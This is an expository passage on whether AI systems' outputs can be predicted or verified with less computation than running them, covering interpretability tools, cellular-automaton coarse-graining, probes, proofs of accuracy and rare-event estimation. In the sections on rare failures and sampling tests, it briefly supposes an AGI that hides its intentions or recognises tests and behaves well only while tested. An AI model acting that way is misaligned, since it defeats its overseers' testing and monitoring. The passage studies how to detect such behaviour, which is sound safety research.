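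Interpretability of language models has advanced too. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its researchers replaced parts of a model with features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features affect each other as the model responds to a prompt. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model often activated features for candidate rhyme words before it began the second line.

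The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and it did not explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to. Working through a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. The method also explains a response after the model has processed the prompt, much as ecologists explain an invasion after it has happened. In the Texas experiment, however, the researchers went further and changed the answer in a way they expected.

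*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The lens measures how patterns of internal activity affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The Anthropic researchers call the set of patterns it finds the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing remains unavailable.

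In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. A concept can therefore appear there before the later layers produce a word. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method is not limited to Claude.

This result weakens Park's suggestion that intentions must be complicated inside a network even when they are simple to describe, because some concepts that affect a model's output can be read from its activity. But the lens is designed to find concepts the model could put into words, so it could miss a harmful tendency in the rest of the processing. It also needs the activity of a running model, so researchers can't use it to predict what a model will do before running it. It is better suited to the use Beren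 had in mind in 2022, where researchers watch a system running in isolation and stop it if they see signs of deception.

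## Experiments on predicting a single run

A tool like the Jacobian lens can't replace the run, but other experiments directly test whether people can predict a particular computation's result, or some feature of it, with less computation than the run takes. The simplest use cellular automata, because experimenters know the whole rule and starting row and can check every forecast exactly.

### Forecasting blocks instead of cells

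Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether an automaton that is hard to predict cell by cell might be easier to predict at a larger scale. Their method, coarse-graining, has four steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection, a table that assigns a single value to every possible block. At least two different blocks must share a value, so the projection throws some detail away.
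3. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for N steps and project the middle block that results.
4. Check whether this value depends only on the projected values of the three starting blocks. If it does, the results form a new rule that the blocks obey. If not, try another projection or block size.

When the check succeeds, the new rule's forecast is exact. Running it for t steps gives the same block values as running the original rule for N × t steps and then projecting. The new rule uses 1/N as many cells and 1/N as many steps, so a run takes about 1/N² as many updates.

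Rule 105 is easy to work through by hand. Under this rule, a new cell is black when an even number of the three cells above it are black. With 1 for black, the new cell is 1 + p + q + r, where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 2. Take blocks of two cells, and give a block the value 1 if its cells match and 0 if they differ. Six neighbouring cells a, b, c, d, e, f then form three blocks with the values 1 + a + b, 1 + c + d and 1 + e + f. One step of Rule 105 turns the middle four cells into

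1 + a + b + c, 1 + b + c + d, 1 + c + d + e, 1 + d + e + f.

In the next step, every term that appears an even number of times cancels, and the middle two cells become a + c + e and b + d + f. The new block's value is 1 + a + b + c + d + e + f. The three starting values add up to 3 + a + b + c + d + e + f, which has the same remainder when divided by 2. So each new block value is the sum of three old ones, which is Rule 150.

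Suppose the six cells form the blocks 10, 11 and 01. Only the middle block has matching cells, so the block values are 0, 1 and 0, and Rule 150 gives 1. Running the cells directly turns 101101 into 1111 and then 00, a matching pair, which has the predicted value of 1.

Rule 105 illustrates the method but doesn't require it, because rules with such simple algebra have shortcuts that lose no detail. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives one for Rule 102, under which each new cell is the sum of the old cell and its right neighbour. If T is a power of two, a cell's colour after T steps is the sum of the starting values of that cell and the one T places to its right. For T = 1,024, the direct method needs 524,800 updates, while the shortcut scans along about a thousand cells and does one addition.

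Coarse-graining achieves more with Rule 146, whose pattern looks random. A new cell is black if the three cells above it are all black, or if only the left or only the right one is. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and called a block black only if all its cells were. Trying the possible combinations shows that three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row. An all-black block must therefore come from nine black cells three steps earlier, in the block itself and both its neighbours. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier.

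Black regions under Rule 128 shrink from both ends until they vanish, so forecasting them takes almost no work. Swapping one partly white block for another can change Rule 146's detailed pattern without limit, but it doesn't change the forecast of which blocks are completely black. Once the black blocks have vanished, the forecast is correct but gives very little information about the random-looking pattern, only that no block is completely black.

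*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) gives a more useful example using Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic. Black cells are cars, and each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. If we label blocks of two cells by the number of cars they contain, the labels change according to their own rule, which tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams but not the exact position of every car.

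In all, they found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. Rule 30 is the standard example of irreducibility. They don't know whether these failures have a deep cause, but they suspect a lack of computing power. There are already 65,534 non-trivial ways to map blocks of four cells to two values, and they could not search all the mappings for larger blocks.

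### What coarse-graining did for Rule 110

Rule 110 is a harder test, since predicting it is P-complete and it is universal, which is why Israeli and Goldenfeld treat it as irreducible. They found that the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row, because no row produces it under this rule. If we give that pattern the value 1 and every other block of five cells the value 0, all the blocks are 0 after the first step. Another pattern, 13 cells long, can appear during the first 12 steps but never later.

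They call this result trivial, and it is trivial as a description of Rule 110. But it rules out an event at all later times, as "this program will never send an email" does, and it holds for every starting row, including rows that encode arbitrary programs.

Keeping more of Rule 110's detail saved less work. With blocks of 12 cells, they could drop 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block values without losing anything that affects the long-run pattern. They also noticed that many blocks never occur after the first few steps. Leaving these out reduces the rule table for blocks of 21 cells to about 3% of its full size. At each block size the saving is a constant factor, which is consistent with irreducibility.

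A universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik, has a richer coarse-grained version. Albert and Culik left part of the rule undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by having a cell keep its colour in those cases. They could then group the cells in pairs and give each pair one of four values, which never changes. This exactly predicts three kinds of lasting structure, although other questions about the same automaton are undecidable.

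They also argue that almost every automaton has a coarse-grained version if the blocks are large enough. The rule table for large blocks is enormous, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so it is much more regular than a random table. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a simpler version. Among randomly chosen four-colour rules, which have tables of the same size, only about one in 16 million does. They could not prove the argument and relied on numerical tests with up to 10,000 random rules each. Some of the successes are like the 01010 result, where a single pattern never recurs, but the trend persisted when they allowed only projections that split the block values evenly.

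People can only choose among the projections that work for a given automaton. The version of Rule 146 that follows solid black blocks is no help in predicting the colour of one isolated cell. Similarly, an exact coarse-grained description of an AGI would be of little use to its developers unless it covered what they were worried about, such as deception. Finding a suitable description may also take a lot of computation, even if using it doesn't.

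### Networks trained to skip steps

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for simpler rules. Another way to look for shortcuts is to train a neural network on examples, which doesn't require the researcher to specify what a shortcut should look like. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, trained small transformers on rows of 20 cells. Each cell depended on five cells in the previous row, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. Given ten consecutive rows, the network had to predict a later one. The test used only rules that were absent from the training data.

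*Beyond Memorization* (2025) continued this work with a stricter measure, which counts a prediction as correct only if all 20 cells are correct. The accuracies below are for four-layer networks in both papers. The last column shows how many layers Burtsev's networks needed to predict that far ahead when he trained them on several future rows at once.

| Steps ahead | Cells right, 2024 | Whole rows right, 2025 | Layers needed, 2024 |
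|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 4 |
| 3 | under 75% | under 25% | 7 |
| 4 | under 75% | under 25% | 10 |

The main difficulty was applying the rule repeatedly. Even when Burtsev gave the network the rule, it got only about 75% of cells right at three and four steps, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Training it to output the rule along with the prediction raised this to about 85%. *Beyond Memorization* found no such benefit, so it is unclear how general the improvement is.

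Writing out intermediate rows greatly improved predictions. Networks trained to produce each row in turn predicted more than 90% of whole rows correctly up to four steps ahead. A network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer, could predict three steps ahead once it could generate intermediate tokens. Without intermediate tokens, extra layers helped with three steps but not with four, even in a network of 16 layers. Widening the layers hardly helped.

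The same paper gave language models the task as a game in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 72% of rounds correctly one step ahead and 69% four steps ahead. No model reached 10% in a harder version with 20 friends. Accuracy was also lower for rules whose patterns look random or contain interacting structures. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

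We would expect this pattern if the networks simulate the automaton step by step, using a few layers for each step. But running a 20-cell row directly for four steps takes only 80 cell updates, far less arithmetic than the transformer uses to predict the result. So these experiments test whether a network can reach the result in fewer sequential steps, not whether it can do so with less total computation. The networks' failures are also weak evidence that no shortcut exists, since training may not have found one.

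### Drafting with a small model

Companies that run language models save money if they can produce the same text faster. One common method is speculative decoding, which pairs a large model with a small one:

1. The small model drafts a few tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in a single pass, which gives its own choice of token at every position.
3. The program keeps the draft up to the first token on which the models disagree, puts the large model's choice there, and starts a new draft.

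If the large model always picks its most probable token, the text matches what it would have written alone, apart from tiny rounding differences. Many systems instead choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, which requires a different test. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gives it q, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small one, each with probability proportional to the difference.

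For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the small model gives them 60% and 40%. The program accepts every drafted A and three-quarters of the drafted Bs. It replaces the rejected Bs, which are 10% of all drafts, with A. A then appears 70% of the time, just as it would if the large model ran alone, and the program accepts 90% of the drafted tokens.

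The 92–95% agreement that Du and colleagues found between a small model and one with 144 times as many parameters can serve as an acceptance rate. Let α be the chance that each drafted token is acceptable, and assume these chances are independent. With drafts of eight tokens, the average number of tokens produced per pass of the large model, including the one it adds itself, is

(1 − α⁹) / (1 − α).

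This comes to 6.6 tokens for α = 0.92 and 7.4 for α = 0.95, so the large model needs about a seventh as many sequential passes. But it processes nine positions in each pass to produce about seven tokens, so the total arithmetic, including the small model's share, rises by 22–37%. The method still saves time because a graphics processor spends much of each pass moving parameters from memory, so processing nine positions can take little longer than one.

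Speculative decoding shortens the serial chain of steps that makes a language model's text seem hard to predict. But it still runs the large model on every token to get the exact text, and it does more arithmetic than ordinary decoding, so it doesn't refute the no-shortcut premise.

Leaving out the large model's check would save nearly all the arithmetic, since the small model does very little of it, but errors would then accumulate. With 95% agreement on each token, the chance of matching 100 tokens in a row is about 0.6%, and with 92% it is about 0.02%. A different text can still lead to the same answer, but the small model's much lower accuracy on its own shows that it often doesn't.

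### Distillation and least effort

A small model predicts a large model's output better if it has been trained to imitate the large model. In distillation, developers collect a large model's responses to many prompts and train a smaller "student" model to reproduce them. They can also train the student on the large model's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. Training then typically reduces the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the large model's probability for a token and q is the student's. This sum is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities.

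A student model with one billion parameters needs about a fiftieth as much computation per token as a model that uses 50 billion. Training the student takes extra computation, but developers only have to do it once, however many questions it later answers. If the student gives the same answers as the large model on some kind of question, the large model's computation had a shortcut for those questions. The developers still have to run both models on a sample of questions to know how often they agree, and agreement on the sample doesn't guarantee agreement on questions of a different kind.

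*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which proposes a brain-inspired design for language models, argues that such shortcuts should be rare. It suggests that trained systems are likely to solve their task with the least computation available. A system that learned to predict the currents in a network of resistors, for example, would use something like Ohm's law rather than follow every electron. By this argument, if a system's own computation could be approximated with less computation, training would have led to the approximation instead.

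But ordinary training rewards accurate output, and the network's design mostly fixes how much computation each token takes, so training puts little pressure on the network to use less. QwQ's first round of training clearly left it using more computation than it needed, because further training cut its reasoning by about half without lowering its accuracy. The argument also compares only methods that do the same task. A student model that handles only common questions, or a program that predicts only whether an answer will be yes or no, does a smaller task and may need less computation even if the original network is as efficient as possible.

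### Reading an answer before the model writes it

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If its state at the start already contains the answer, someone who can read that state can skip the rest of the run. Researchers look for the answer with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a very simple probe for yes-or-no questions. The researchers record the activations just before the reasoning starts and average them separately for the questions that the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no". Subtracting the "no" average from the "yes" average gives a direction. For a new question, they measure how closely the activations point in that direction, and a close match suggests the model will answer "yes".

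The model still has to process the question before anyone can use the probe. If the question has 100 tokens and the reasoning has 10,000, processing the question takes about 1% of the whole run's computation, ignoring the extra work for attention.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tried to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would solve math problems correctly. They balanced the problems so that each model got half of them right, which means that guessing scores 50%. They also trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone. This baseline shows how much the wording of a problem gives away. Before the models had written a single token, the accuracies were:

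| Model and problems | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama, olympiads | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral, algebra | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral, olympiads | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe did better than the text-only baseline in all six cases, but by at most 7.3 percentage points. In five of them, the baseline achieved more than two-thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing. So the activations contain some information about the coming run, but much of the probe's success could come from recognising which problems look hard.

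Predicting that an answer will be right also doesn't reveal the answer to someone who can't solve the problem. To test whether the answer itself could be obtained early, Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama partway through its reasoning on 100 problems from each set and told it to answer at once. Halfway through, the forced answer matched the eventual one for 40 of the algebra problems, 28 of the olympiad problems and 42 of the school problems. Even after 99% of the reasoning, only 81, 57 and 88 matched. They had not trained the model to answer early, so a better method might recover the eventual answer more often.

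Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly can carry over to new subjects. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia questions and found that the probes also worked on other tests of knowledge, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did.

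Long reasoning seems to make the signal harder to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports the AUROC of probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, reached 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so the activations held some information in a form the linear probe missed.

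How early probes can read a model's final answer depends on the questions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the probes identified the final answer significantly more often than the 28% expected by chance, well before the reasoning began. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually. The model has probably largely settled the easier questions before it starts to write, while the hard ones need the long computation.

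For safety, decisions to act matter more than answers to test questions. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues used probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. The probes predicted this with high confidence before the model made the call, and sometimes before it wrote any reasoning. Changing the activations along the direction the probe had found reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, so the direction has some influence on the decision. The written reasoning often justified the reversed decision, so the reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produced the decision.

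*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite timing for a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Over the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, not statistically better than the 0.631 of a text-only baseline. At the end, their AUROC jumped to 0.976. By then a probe may be picking up a decision the model has already written down, so the high score doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the decision early.

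*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) discusses a similar result, in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the reasoning was complete. It also separates a signal for the final answer from a signal for whatever the model is about to write, since the two are easy to confuse when probing near the end. Together, these experiments support early forecasts for some decisions and many easy questions, but not for reasoning models in general.

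### Why the remaining cases matter

Accuracy is averaged over the inputs in a test, so a high figure can hide the failures that matter most. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, trained networks to continue a pattern on an 8 × 8 grid for eight steps. One standard network predicted 96.3% of the cells correctly but got all 512 cells right in only 18.9% of runs. They calculate that even if a network got 99.9% of cells right and its errors were independent, about two in five runs would contain a mistake.

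The errors were concentrated in rare situations. An improved network got 99.7% of runs completely right, and every training run that fell short had failed to learn one of the two rarest situations, each of which makes up about 0.2% of cells. Longer training and a larger network did not fix this. A rare situation contributes little to the average error, so training does little to correct mistakes on it.

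The same thing could happen with a program that predicts an AGI. Suppose the AGI does something harmful in one task out of 10,000. A program that always predicts "no harm" would be right 99.99% of the time but would catch none of the harmful cases. A better predictor might catch 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. In a million tasks, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful cases and raise nearly 50,000 false alarms. Developers could run the flagged tasks in full on an isolated copy of the AGI, which would take about a twentieth of the computation needed to check every task this way, but they would have no warning of the ten harmful cases the predictor missed.

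Those ten could well be unusual in other ways. A small model agrees with a large one on most tokens, yet it fails on many questions that the large model can answer, and those questions are why people use the large model. Probes also find answers earlier on easy questions than on hard ones. If an AGI caused harm mainly in unfamiliar situations that needed long reasoning, predictors would have the fewest examples and the weakest signals in those situations. An AGI that hid its intentions would be even harder to predict, because its behaviour in tests would be misleading.

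Lloyd, quoted in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), described a similar limit for general predictors. No one can predict every decision of every decision-maker, though someone may be able to predict some decision-makers all the time and every decision-maker some of the time. His result comes from a theorem about all possible programs, whereas the failures in these experiments come from particular networks and training data.

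A predictor can get a case wrong even when predicting it takes little computation. When Guo and Liu set the network's detectors by hand to recognise every situation, including the rarest, it made no mistakes on unseen rules. The rare cases had been hard to learn from examples, but with the right detectors the network needed no more computation for them than for the common ones.

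## Proving and estimating facts about a network across many inputs

The claim "this AGI will never deceive its operators" covers every input the AGI will ever receive. Even a developer who could predict any single run perfectly would need an enormous number of predictions to verify it, because each prediction covers only one input. Like the exhaustive check that Melo and colleagues describe, this would never finish for inputs of realistic length.

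There can be a shortcut to a fact about all inputs even when there is no known shortcut for a single run. For example, nobody knows how to find the colour of a distant cell in Rule 30's centre column without a large computation, but the coin-toss argument shows in a few lines that a cell is black for half of all starting rows.

### Three million tests without a failure

The usual substitute for checking every input is to check a random sample. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet, and a tester tries n inputs drawn independently from the same source. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result, known as the rule of three, is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when none of the n trials fails.

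After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can exclude a failure rate above 1%. Excluding a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials to exclude the same rate.

At Mistral Large 4's price of about two cents for 10,000 tokens of reasoning, three million runs of that length cost about $63,000, which a large developer can easily afford. But if a system handles a billion tasks a day and fails once in a million, it fails a thousand times a day. Excluding a failure rate above one in a billion would take three billion trials, costing about $63 million, and the developer would have to repeat them after every change to the model.

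The rule also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the real ones. This assumption can fail because people who want a model to misbehave search for unusual prompts. An AI that recognises tests may also behave well in all three million of them and still misbehave in real use. Extrapolating from test data to rarer failures has the same weakness.

Looking inside the network can sometimes replace the trials. Suppose a network outputs 1 for a single secret combination of 100 bits and 0 for everything else. A tester would need about 10^30 random trials to have a good chance of finding the combination. But if the network is a single neuron whose weight for each bit is positive where the combination has a 1 and negative where it has a 0, anyone can read the combination from the signs of the weights. Real networks are much harder to read, so researchers have started with very small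 ones.

### Proofs about a network that picks the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small, single-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can check all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

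The models all solve the task the same way. They give each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold with every increase of 1, and then mostly copy the number with the most weight. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 30, the 40 gets more than 200,000 times as much weight as the 30, so the model outputs 40.

Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, so running the calculation on a particular network gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. The number of FLOP in the calculation measures the proof's length.

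Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. The simplest runs the model on every sequence. Another checks only sequences containing at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which is enough because of a property of these networks. To certify the sequence 12, 40, 7, 30, for instance, it checks sequences made of 40, 30 and 12 and sequences made of 40, 30 and 7. The remaining 100 strategies avoid checking all such triples by approximating parts of the network.

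| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy, average | FLOP, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 3.4 × 10^7 |
| Avoid checking all triples | 70.2% | 2.1 × 10^6 |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2.1 × 10^6 |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees and required more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the parameters that an explanation leaves free. Running every sequence leaves about 2^30 free, the second strategy about 2^14, and the shortest proofs 2^12 or 2^13. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.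 *Evaluating Explanations*, a paper on interpretability, therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means (*Evaluating Explanations* (2025)).

The last two rows of the table differ only in how they handle sums, which is the main obstacle to proving facts about larger networks. Suppose one part of a network contributes 0 in situation A and 10 in situation B, while another contributes 10 in A and 0 in B. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately guarantees only 0, because it combines the first part's minimum in A with the second part's minimum in B. Gross and colleagues avoided some of this loss by moving the shared dependence into one of the parts before taking minimums.

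They could not do this for the small irregularities that their explanation treated as noise. When they approximated several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A deep network has many more places where errors could combine, so this problem would probably get worse in larger networks.

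Even the good guarantees are too weak to rule out rare failures. A model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still fail on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. Only the strategy of running the model on every sequence could show that it fails on fewer than one in a million, or at most 16 sequences. The proofs also need an exact definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give for the largest of four numbers but hard for deception. Melo and colleagues' proposal for a judge of acceptable outputs has the same difficulty.

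### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

A proof about a network has to hold even if the parts it leaves unexplained combine in the worst possible way, but an estimate can assume that they combine in a typical way. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests such estimates on outputs that random sampling would almost never find. A sample of n inputs will usually include none that produce an output whose probability is far below 1/n, so it can't distinguish between two such probabilities, such as 10^−10 and 10^−20.

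They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words and word fragments. For each combination, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranked first on a random input with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs of the model, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

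The first kind of method, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from an altered source that makes the rare output more likely. It then corrects for the change by giving an input that is a thousand times more common in the altered source a thousandth of the weight. One version adjusts the probabilities at each position in the text separately. Another takes a random walk through complete inputs, which lets it find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

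The second kind, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary inputs instead of searching for one that produces the rare output. It fits a probability distribution to the activations near the end of the network and calculates how often that distribution would yield the rare output. The main version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so 65,536 recordings yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score.

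Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Its position-by-position version worked better on the smaller models, and its random-walk version worked better on the larger ones. The bell curve did only slightly better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate, which is about as well as plain sampling could do with so few runs.

The comparison makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A developer without such probabilities could not make this adjustment. The task was also much simpler than predicting harmful behaviour. Each input token was independent of the others and the rare output was a single token, whereas a harmful plan would usually take many tokens or actions.

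*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as zero because it finds no input that produces them. The splitting method tends to overestimate rare events, since two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated without being independent. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches a first score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for nine levels, the final event has a probability of one in a billion.

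Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation despite its lower accuracy, because it could work when nobody can find an input that produces the output in question. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but the codes behave as if random, so the probability of that code is about 1 in 2^256. Estimating this coarse-grained fact about all inputs takes almost no computation.

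### Matching sampling from the weights

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI alignment. Its researchers now want to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights with less computation than sampling needs. They would then train the network to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if no catastrophe had occurred in testing.

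The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10^−18, so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

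The conjecture behind the programme is the *matching sampling principle*. It concerns a network design M with parameters θ, which takes two strings of bits, a context c and an input x, and outputs a number. For every M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π of length at most O(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²);
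2. averaged over random c, the squared difference between G(θ, π, c, ε) and the mean of M_θ(c, x) over random x is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x;
3. G is "mechanistic".

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. So the claim is that an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given an explanation about as long as the list of parameters. The context is there to stop the explanation from just stating the answer.

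The third condition has no formal definition yet. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator works out the average from the network's structure, without ever assuming that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs tried. A sampler would estimate the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at about 0.0001 unless the explanation gave a reason to expect 1 on other inputs too. This caution is meant for models that might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

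An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so there is also a "train and explain" version. Under this version, for every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into parameters, there is an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into an explanation in time at most O(Time(T)). The estimator must then satisfy the same three conditions, with the error averaged over s as well as c. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total computation would double, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

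Neither version conflicts with the no-shortcut premise. The estimator may take as long as 1/ε² full runs, and if the output doesn't depend on x, it can just run the program. The principle is meant to hold even for arbitrary programs that stop after a million steps, including ones whose individual runs have no shortcut. The conjecture doesn't claim that estimators will do far better than sampling on trained networks. That is a further hope, based on the large amount of structure in such networks.

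The programme also rests on a looser idea, the *no-coincidence principle*. In the informal version given in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, there must be a structural reason whenever something behaves in a way that a simple estimate would make very unlikely. One example would be a network whose average output is far from what one would expect of random weights. For AlphaZero, the reason might fit in a short program, because the rules of some board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its parameters. But recovering the parameters from that program would mean repeating the training, so a useful explanation would have to be longer and quicker to use.

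### Results for random networks

The first successes came on problems that involve no training. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that can compete with sampling on several random problems, including estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then did the same for a simple kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP passes its input through a series of layers, and every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They used networks with random weights and estimated the average output over random inputs.

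Calculating an average output mathematically can take less work than estimating it by sampling, as in the case of a single neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the total input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

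In a whole network, the totals only approximately follow bell curves. Wu and colleagues therefore track *cumulants*, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones describe how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running any input through the network.

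For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time of order n/ε², so its speedup over sampling grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and an ε² of at most order 1/n².

In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms began to lose to sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count FLOP, and the current programs' advantage is smaller in running time.

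The method did especially well on rare events. On networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as running 5,695 samples would take. If the event never occurred in that many samples, the rule of three would only rule out probabilities above about one in 1,900. The method's typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

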